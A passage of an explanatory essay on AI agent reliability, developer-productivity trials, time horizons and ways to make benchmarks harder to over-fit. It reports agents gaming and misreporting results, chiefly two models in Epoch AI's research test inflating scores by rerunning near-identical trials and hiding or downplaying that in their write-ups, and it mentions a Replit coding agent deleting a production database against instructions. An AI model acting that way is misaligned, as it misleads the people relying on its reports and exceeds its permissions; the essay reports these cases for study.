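The best recent models repeat their successes more often. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 507 business tasks, such as updating an insurance claim or granting an employee access to an application, and ran each task 20 times:

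| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | pass^20 as a share of pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 80% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 closely resemble the invented pair. Their averages differ by one point, but GPT-6 Astra completed nearly three times as many tasks in all 20 attempts. Kimi-K3 completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once, so it rarely lacked the ability to do a task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a large gap between pass@1 and pass@k suggests RL might help by making the successful behaviour more frequent, although the gap doesn't predict how much training would help.

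### Four measures of reliability

Repeatability is only one part of what people mean by a reliable colleague. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars, and divided reliability into four parts:

| Part | What it covers | How the team tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result, similar actions and similar cost each time | Five runs of every task |
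| Robustness | Success despite small changes and faults | Reworded instructions, altered data formats and deliberate tool failures |
| Predictability | Confidence that matches actual success | Asked the agent afterwards how likely it was to be right |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm results | Had a language model review the record of each run |

For consistency of results, they used this formula, where *T* is the number of tasks and *p*ₜ is the agent's success rate on task *t*:

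$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2$$

A task that the agent always solves or always fails counts as 1, and a task that it solves half the time counts as 0. The steady agent therefore scores 1.0, and the erratic one scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. But with only five runs per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.49 on average, because five runs often agree by luck. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2.

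According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the team's results, the first version of the paper used a mistaken formula for consistency. It gave zero to any task on which the runs did not all succeed or all fail, so one failure in five runs lowered the score as much as two or three. The team's early summary, *New Paper*, therefore reports consistency of only 30% to 75%. The corrected scores, from a slightly different set of models, range from 55% to 87%.

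An agent can get a high consistency score by failing consistently. The least accurate of the 15 agents on the tracker succeeded only 16.7% of the time but had the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80.

Robustness is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. One change was to return a flight's departure time as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". Tool failures, such as errors from a service the agent relied on, occurred with a probability of 20%.

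Predictability combines calibration, where an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, with the ability to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that always reports 80% confidence and succeeds 80% of the time is well calibrated, but its reports don't help users decide which results to check. The Brier score reflects both abilities. It is based on the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure.

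The team left safety out of the overall reliability score, because an average would hide a rare disaster among thousands of harmless runs.

### Has reliability risen as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web research and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. (They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.)

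Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

Some aspects of reliability improved more than others. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their average confidence came closer to their real success rate. But on GAIA they got no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. This is consistent with OWE-Bench, where agents' forecasts about hidden cases were too optimistic.

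Most models handled tool failures and altered data formats well, but they handled reworded tasks less well, especially on GAIA. An airline agent has only a few possible actions, so slightly misreading a task may do no harm. An agent searching the web can make an early mistake and base its later steps on it.

The comparison between accuracy and reliability is less clear than the headline suggests. The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and 12 of the 15 agents already score above 0.9 on robustness, so a third of the score has little room to rise. The Brier score creates a bias in the other direction because it tends to improve with accuracy. An agent that correctly reports an 80% chance of success on every task scores 0.84, and one that correctly reports 50% scores 0.75. On the tracker, the six most reliable agents are also the six most accurate.

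Li and colleagues' results also suggest more progress on repeatability. GPT-4o's pass^8 on the τ-bench shop tasks was about 40% of its pass@1, whereas Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra kept 71% and 80% of theirs over 20 attempts. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it is hard to reconcile with two years of almost no progress, at least for structured work of this kind. Even so, Opus 5 failed at least once on more than half of the business tasks.

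Neither GAIA nor τ-bench is a software engineering benchmark, and the team tried only one harness on each. For coding, *EvoWeb* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5's overall grade had a standard deviation of 0.004 across three runs, compared with about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8. This is promising, but the average can stay steady while many individual task results change, as happened in *AgentLens*.

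Some apparent unreliability comes from vague instructions. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested agents on desktop software. When a request had several reasonable readings, an agent might choose a different one each time, and the grader accepted only some of them. When the team rewrote the requests to state what the grader would check, the share of tasks that an agent using GPT-5 completed in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. By contrast, purely cosmetic changes to the screen lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's share from 61.2% to 55.7%.

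### How errors add up over a long task

Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose a task takes *N* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is *p*ᴺ. When each step succeeds 99% of the time, that chance falls below half at 69 steps and is about 37% at 100.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that a slight gain in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish. By the same formula, at 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance of success stays above half until step 693, about ten times as far as at 99%.

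This is too pessimistic for an agent that can correct its mistakes. A coding agent that mistypes a function's name will usually see an error message and fix the name. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,403 errors by agents doing web and desktop tasks and found that the agents corrected 725 of them (52%) without help, often within a few steps. In one case, an agent typed a departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed at the next step and went back to the airline's site. Recovery rates ranged from 33% to 66% across the four models tested. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, recovered from only about 19% of its faulty steps.

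If an agent corrects a share *r* of its errors at no other cost, and makes an error on 1% of steps, the chance of finishing 100 steps with no uncorrected error is

$$\left(1 - 0.01\,(1-r)\right)^{100}$$

| Share of errors corrected | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 19% | 44% |
| 52% | 62% |
| 90% | 90% |

Errors also aren't independent, which can make matters worse. An agent that misunderstands a codebase at the start may base every later change on the same false assumption. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If errors were independent, it would have succeeded on 33.0% of tasks about four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. That model seems to be unusually bad at long tasks. Across all ten models in the study, average success fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, a smaller drop than the same calculation predicts (to about 34%).

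Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, changed his mind about this. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that METR's results for tasks of different lengths fit a constant risk of failure for each minute that a person would need. In February 2026, after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded that the risk probably falls as the task continues. Hamilton's model has the form

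$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/H)^k}$$

where *S* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and *H* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A constant risk means *k* = 1, but Hamilton's estimates for AI models cluster around 0.6. On a task ten times as long as *H*, the chance of success is then about 6% instead of 0.1%. On a task a tenth as long as *H*, it is 84% instead of 93%.

Agents do better on long tasks than the old model predicts, but worse on short ones. One possible reason is that agents can recover from mistakes. Another is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so an agent may have little trouble with some long tasks and no chance on others. The estimates are hardly usable for very high reliability, because two formulas that fit the data about equally well differ by a factor of 20 on the longest task an agent can complete 99% of the time.

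### When another attempt helps

Repeated attempts help when someone can tell which attempt worked and discard the rest. Yao and colleagues therefore considered pass@k suitable for code, which unit tests can check, and pass^k suitable for customer service. In an extreme case, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) divided a task into the smallest possible steps and corrected errors along the way, but few engineering jobs can be divided so easily.

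Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues let their agents try again up to five times after the benchmark's grader reported a failure. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 55.7% for GPT-5 and from 35.7% to 49.6% for Kimi K2.5. When the agents also got an explanation of what was wrong, the share rose to about 63% for both models. However, this feedback came from the same grader that decided the agents' scores, and users with a new task rarely have feedback that good.

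When tests are imperfect, the solutions they accept are more likely to be wrong on harder tasks. Datacurve estimated that SWE-Bench Pro's tests reject 24% of correct solutions and accept 8.5% of wrong ones. Suppose an agent makes independent attempts at a task until one passes tests with these error rates. If 80% of its attempts are correct, the accepted solution will be wrong only about 3% of the time. If 10% are correct, the accepted solution will be wrong about half the time, because the tests see many more wrong attempts.

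Asking a second agent to check the work may help less than expected. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Two agents that each miss 10% of faults will both miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but the second check adds nothing if they miss the same faults.

Trying again doesn't help if an agent has already done something that can't be undone. A coding agent that works in a separate copy of a project can fail several times and waste little more than time and computing, but an agent that issues refunds or changes a live database may do damage on its first attempt. In 2025, an AI coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database despite instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues argue that testing how an agent handles reworded instructions and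 how severe its errors are could have exposed the risk beforehand, although they didn't run those tests on Replit's agent.

Failed actions aren't always obvious, either. In Li and colleagues' business tasks, many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had changed some records, so nothing would have prompted a second try. In about 80% of failures on average, the main problem was that the agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search, and it sometimes carried on as if the step had worked. This result is less reassuring than the high scores for robustness to tool failures, probably because a brief outage is easier to handle than a request the system has correctly refused.

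How reliable an agent needs to be therefore depends on whether someone reviews its work before it takes effect. A developer who reviews every change can get good use from an agent that fails one time in five. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that for high-stakes, unsupervised work, accuracy would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. At 99.9%, an agent that handles 1,000 requests a day would still get about one wrong every day.

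## Do rising scores show up in real work?

Sutskever was partly trying to explain why AI's economic impact looked so small compared with its test scores. If most of the rise in scores came from over-fitting, people who work with the newest models should get little more done than people who used older ones. METR has looked for a difference in productivity by timing programmers at work.

### Timing programmers with and without AI

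Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe METR's first trial. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The tasks averaged two hours, and the developers recorded their own time. The team defined the effect of AI as

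$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time without AI}]} - 1$$

so a negative value means that AI saved time. The result was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. At that rate, a task that takes two hours by hand takes about 23 minutes longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still thought it had cut it by 20%.

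This result is now historical, since the developers worked between February and June 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They also knew their projects unusually well, which left an assistant less to add, and only 44% had previously used Cursor, the main AI editor in the trial. Their mistake about their own speed is still relevant because many claims about AI and productivity are based on users' own reports.

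METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted over 800 tasks. METR's February 2026 update gives the results:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals include zero, so the raw figures are only weak evidence that AI saved time. But METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the trial lost the people and tasks that AI helped most. More developers than before refused to take part, since they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

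A few missing tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Across all ten, AI cuts the work from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the trial will measure no saving.

METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers did other work while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

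The blogger TFD (2026) re-analysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* to see how much the missing tasks might matter. AI saved 6% of the time across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a gain of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Developers could therefore partly predict where AI would help, so holding back the most promising tasks probably lowered METR's estimate. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable ones in the data, which gave a saving of about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to produce a high estimate, but they still can't account for tasks unlike any in the sample, such as the one that takes 20 hours by hand.

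METR has since tried a study design in which nobody has to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight working hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

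The pilot's result is direct evidence that a better model helps people finish real work sooner. But the pilot used only one task, and performance on it can be measured with a stopwatch, so benchmark gains should carry over to it more easily than to most work. It also compared two models only with each other, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working by hand.

### How long a task can a model finish?

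METR also measures what models can do on their own. It collects human completion times for a set of software and research tasks, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the human completion time rises. A model's time horizon is the human completion time at which its curve crosses 50%, not the time the model takes.

Few people would hand over work that fails half the time, so METR also reports the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. That length is much shorter. If *H* is the 50% horizon and success falls with length in the way that Hamilton estimated (with *k* = 0.6), the 80% horizon is

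$$t_{80} = H\left(\log_2 \frac{1}{0.8}\right)^{1/0.6} \approx 0.15\,H$$

A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would then have an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half.

The 50% horizon has grown quickly. These estimates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January:

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
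| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon makes the result of the 2025 trial less surprising. The developers' tasks averaged two hours, so the model would probably have failed most tasks of that length even in METR's tidier test.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported results on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted the same work.

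The exact figures depend heavily on which tasks METR includes. When it expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, its estimated horizon for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The expanded set has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. In a March 2026 note, METR researcher Alexander Barry judged that the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than any choice made in the analysis.

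Doublings of the time horizon aren't equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for the models. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes recent progress more impressive, because much of the growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell within the easy stretch, and all of the growth since then has been beyond it.

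METR also tested models on tasks that software can't score. One was to design a new evaluation of AI systems, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' designs useful. Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score work too, but from a lower level.

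METR drew the same distinction in its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, a restricted Anthropic model. METR considered the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but doubted that it could fully automate AI research. METR based the first judgment mainly on a task about training a small language model faster and on information from Anthropic.

### Code written by AI inside the laboratories

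Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that SWE-bench is a reliable guide to coding ability. He writes that most people he meets at leading laboratories now code entirely through AI, and increasingly have it write the tests and check the code as well. Clark has a stake in AI's success and is giving his impression, but his account is evidence that the gains are real. Those engineers work on private code, where a model can't rely on a memorised fix, and they are well placed to notice when a tool wastes their time.

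Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer's daily output of code in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

That doesn't make an engineer 45 times as productive. Becker and colleagues point out that AI can write longer code that does the same thing, and that developers can split one job into several pull requests without doing more work. Shorter code can also be better. Surge AI's office-trained model solved more of SWE-Bench Pro than the original while adding about a quarter as many lines. When code takes less effort to write, people also write code that wasn't worth writing before, such as extra tests and one-off tools. This code may be useful, but less so than the code they would have written anyway.

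Writing code is also only part of the job. If it once took up a share *f* of an engineer's time and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If an engineer spends half the week coding and AI makes that coding 45 times as fast, the engineer gets through work 1.96 times as fast overall. Even instant coding could only double the pace, because the other half of the work would still take as long as before. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) applies the same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to AI research as a whole.

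One economic estimate of the productivity gain is also far smaller than the increase in code. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 METR research note, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this would make individual researchers somewhat more than twice as productive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments, but OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than either. People still choose what to work on and which results to pursue.

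METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they were between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval for that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and notes that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

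If that is right, AI is doing valuable work at Anthropic on a large scale. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The estimate also relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, so it is good evidence that scores are rising faster but much weaker evidence that they reflect real work.

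### Research projects with no answer key

Two studies gave agents whole research projects. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't have seen or looked up the answers. For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

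The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed sensible directions, some of which impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They then presented the weak negative results as findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. Both finished with hours to spare and more than half of the model budget unspent.

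The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers for dozens of rounds, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. Many pointed out faults that the human experts later found too. The agents responded by adding caveats to the paper instead of running better experiments.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Conference review is harsh and inconsistent even for people. In earlier experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Kirgis and colleagues had no human baseline like the 68% in METR's maintainer study. Kapoor and Narayanan, who led the work with three colleagues, acknowledge that their position in the debate over self-improving AI was already known. Still, scores this low leave little doubt about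 these two papers, and GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

Giving agents a clear score didn't solve the problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents had to invent a new method for the later stages of training a model. The agents could measure their progress at any time, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. The target was the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method invented by people in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

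GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but 15% at equal running time because it slowed training. The method seems to have come from earlier work that the model already had access to. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Both noted in their own records that this would inflate the numbers. Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Someone who delegates research to such an agent has to check every result, which uses up some of the time the agent saves.

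By the time Epoch AI finished the study, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad experiments. Recalling the idea wasn't enough for either model to match the original.

SDPO is a high bar, however, because it is a human method that worked, and the many human attempts that failed weren't used for comparison. Few researchers could expect to match it in a single attempt with the same computing power. The result is strong evidence that these models can't yet replace a successful research team, but it doesn't show how they compare with a typical researcher. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better on the task than models from a year earlier would have.

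### Ordinary professional tasks

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research. It graded each result against a list of what it would expect from an employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these expectations on average.

Epoch AI would still have rejected or sent back every one of those results. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style to follow. Models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis.

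An agent that scores 65% on a benchmark may still finish few real jobs. Suppose a job has ten requirements and an agent meets each one independently 65% of the time. It will meet all ten in about 1% of jobs. At 90% per requirement, it will complete 35% of jobs, and at 95%, 60%. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how the value of an agent's work can stay low while its score climbs, and then rise quickly.

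Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that models can do keeps the average score down, so the test will tend to understate progress. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, and found that none met the employee standard.

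The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 freelance projects that clients paid for, across 23 fields. According to a reader's comment below Hong and colleagues' article, the best agent could automate 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 could automate 1.7%. Of the failures, 45.6% were below a professional standard and another 35.7% were incomplete or badly formed. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, when METR put its time horizon at a few hours, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models would score. They do show that agents completed very little paid work when models already did well on coding benchmarks.

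### Which work keeps pace with the scores?

The same company's agents can do very well on one kind of work and badly on another. In November 2026, OpenAI published data on how its researchers use agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running finished models. The last figure shows that even in programming, agents' performance on real work doesn't always keep pace with their benchmark scores.

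In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the OpenAI data and similar figures from Google to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do. He estimates that the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes in OpenAI's internal data and 9 minutes in Google's, and that benchmark scores for the same models imply horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

An 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length. Suppose 15% of the requests inside a company are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea can't work. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent then has to complete 94% of the possible ones. Under Hamilton's formula, the 80% horizon falls to just over a ninth of its length, while the 50% horizon shrinks by only about a third. Naam discusses this objection, and it could account for much of his gap. People who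 delegate real work face such failures, but a benchmark that has screened out broken tasks shouldn't include them.

The gap is smaller in the 50% figures. If OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, their 50% horizon on that work is probably a little under three hours, about a tenth of the 27 hours on METR's new tasks. The ratio is rough because the tasks and models differ, but METR's maintainer study also found a much shorter horizon when the work had to satisfy a person. A model from early 2025 would probably have failed most of OpenAI's research tasks, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was only an hour even on tidy tasks.

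Much of the progress on benchmarks carries over to real work. As their scores have risen, agents have become better at making code faster, monitoring training runs and producing routine charts, which all have clear goals and results that are easy to check. Agents have probably improved at everyday software development too, but too many tasks dropped out of the best trial for it to show by how much. Their real-world performance lags furthest behind their scores when they have to decide which question is worth asking, notice that an experiment is too weak, or change a large system with many hidden requirements.

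The way companies train their models may explain part of this pattern. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, two areas that companies had targeted and where software can check the answers. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that are easy to check, and those tasks also suit benchmarks. Even a genuine gain on them is therefore weak evidence of a similar gain in research judgement.

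## How can benchmarks be made harder to over-fit?

Most remedies address only one or two causes of a misleading score. New tasks, for example, protect against memorised answers but not against training on the test task. Giving every model the same practice on the task before testing addresses the second problem, but outsiders usually can't train the leading companies' models.

### Tasks newer than the model

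LiveCodeBench dates its contest problems, which lets testers avoid contamination and helps them detect it. Jain and colleagues found that one DeepSeek coding model did much worse on problems published after August 2023, shortly before the model's release. Other models' scores stayed fairly steady, so the newer problems weren't simply harder.

SWE-rebench, from the AI company Nebius, extends the idea to repository repair. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) describes 860 Python tasks, with new ones added every month. Software collects GitHub issues and their fixes, filters them for quality and difficulty, and packages each with a working copy of the project. SWE-rebench also standardises the test setup, so differences between harnesses don't affect the comparison. SWE-bench-Live, which Microsoft researchers started in 2025, also collects new issues automatically.

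New tasks soon become old, and a fair comparison of two models needs tasks newer than both, which may leave only a month or two of material. If a model solves 60% of 50 such tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Scores from different months aren't directly comparable, because one month's bugs may be harder than another's. Collecting tasks automatically also risks the faults that audits found in SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro, and even a new project can contain old code that a model has memorised.

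Collecting tasks automatically can even make training on the test task easier, because the same method can supply both the new test and thousands of practice tasks that closely resemble it. *SWE-rebench* also published over 21,000 tasks, partly because developers lacked good training data for coding agents.

### Marker strings

A marker string is a long random code that a benchmark's authors put in every task file. Model developers can search their training data for the code and delete any document that contains it. Outsiders can give a model the first part of the code and ask for the rest. A model could not guess the rest, so a correct answer shows that it trained on at least one marked document, though not that it learned any solutions.

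Markers are easy to add, but they work only if developers carefully filter marked files out of their training data. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 disclosed that parts of BIG-bench, a large benchmark with such a marker, had entered the training data by mistake. Filtering also misses tasks that someone has copied into a blog post without the marker. A more basic problem for repository repair is that SWE-bench can include markers in its own files but not in Django's, which contain the fixes.

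### Private tasks

If experts write new tasks and keep them secret, a model can't have memorised the answers, and developers can't tune a harness to them. The organiser also has to limit how often a company can submit, since a company can learn about even a hidden test from repeated scores. Agents also have to be prevented from finding the answers during the run. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found that two models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro fell by 14 and 21 points when it restricted internet access and sealed the projects' version history.

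Expert tasks take a lot of work to make (FrontierCode's took over 40 hours each), and private ones are also hard to check. Outsiders found the faults in SWE-Bench Pro because they could read its public tasks. A private benchmark could have just as many faults without anyone knowing.

CursorBench has the strengths and weaknesses of a private test. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that its tasks come from the company's own engineers' sessions with coding agents. In one task, an engineer complained that a job reported failure even though its second and third attempts had succeeded. The agent got this short message, some code and production logs that included irrelevant warnings. The cause was a build tool that had mistranslated one line, so an error from the first attempt carried over to the later ones.

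CursorBench's median request is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 for the public benchmarks Cursor examined. Its median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. CursorBench is therefore much closer to the vague, wide-ranging requests that engineers normally handle. Cursor also updates the benchmark as its engineers give agents harder work, and tasks in the third version are more than twice as large as those in the first.

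Cursor also sells its own model, Composer 2, and has an interest in how it ranks. These are some of the scores from Cursor's report, all for models that newer ones have since replaced:

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 76.8% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 59.1% | 74.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2% | 75.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.4% | 73.8% |
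| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0% | 65.1% |

Composer 2 came second of ten models on Cursor's own test, CursorBench, and fifth on the public SWE-bench Multilingual. Cursor built it from Kimi K2.5 and trained it in its own harness, on tasks meant to resemble its users' work. The training added 25 points on CursorBench and 9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. GPT-5.4's lead over Kimi K2.5 is also much larger on CursorBench (28 points, compared with 12), so most of the difference arises because CursorBench spreads all models further apart. Any remaining advantage Composer 2 has on CursorBench may be useful to Cursor's customers, who will use the model in the harness it was trained in. People outside Cursor can't tell how closely the training tasks resembled the test.

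### Repairing tasks in numbered versions

Benchmark maintainers can also repair faulty tasks instead of replacing the whole set. This mainly addresses bad grading and tasks that stop working over time. One task in the first version of Terminal-Bench was to download a YouTube video. According to Terminal-Bench (2025), YouTube kept changing its bot defences, so a solution that worked one day could fail the next.

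People and language models had checked the tasks in version 2.0 before its release, but users reported over 50 possible faults within months. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the repairs that produced version 2.1. They found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks, some with more than one fault. In 57% of the 28, the instructions and tests didn't match. For example, one test required a database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions didn't mention. In 43%, something outside the task had changed, such as a software package. In 29%, the limits on time, memory or other resources were too tight.

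AI agents did much of the search for faulty tasks. They read each task, earlier attempts and users' complaints, then proposed a repair for a person to approve. Judging from the reported accuracy, they flagged about 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that needed repair. This result overstates their accuracy, because their own findings had helped determine which tasks to repair. In a separate trial on 34 tasks from other benchmarks, people confirmed faults in 12 of the 14 tasks the agents flagged, but also found faults the agents had missed.

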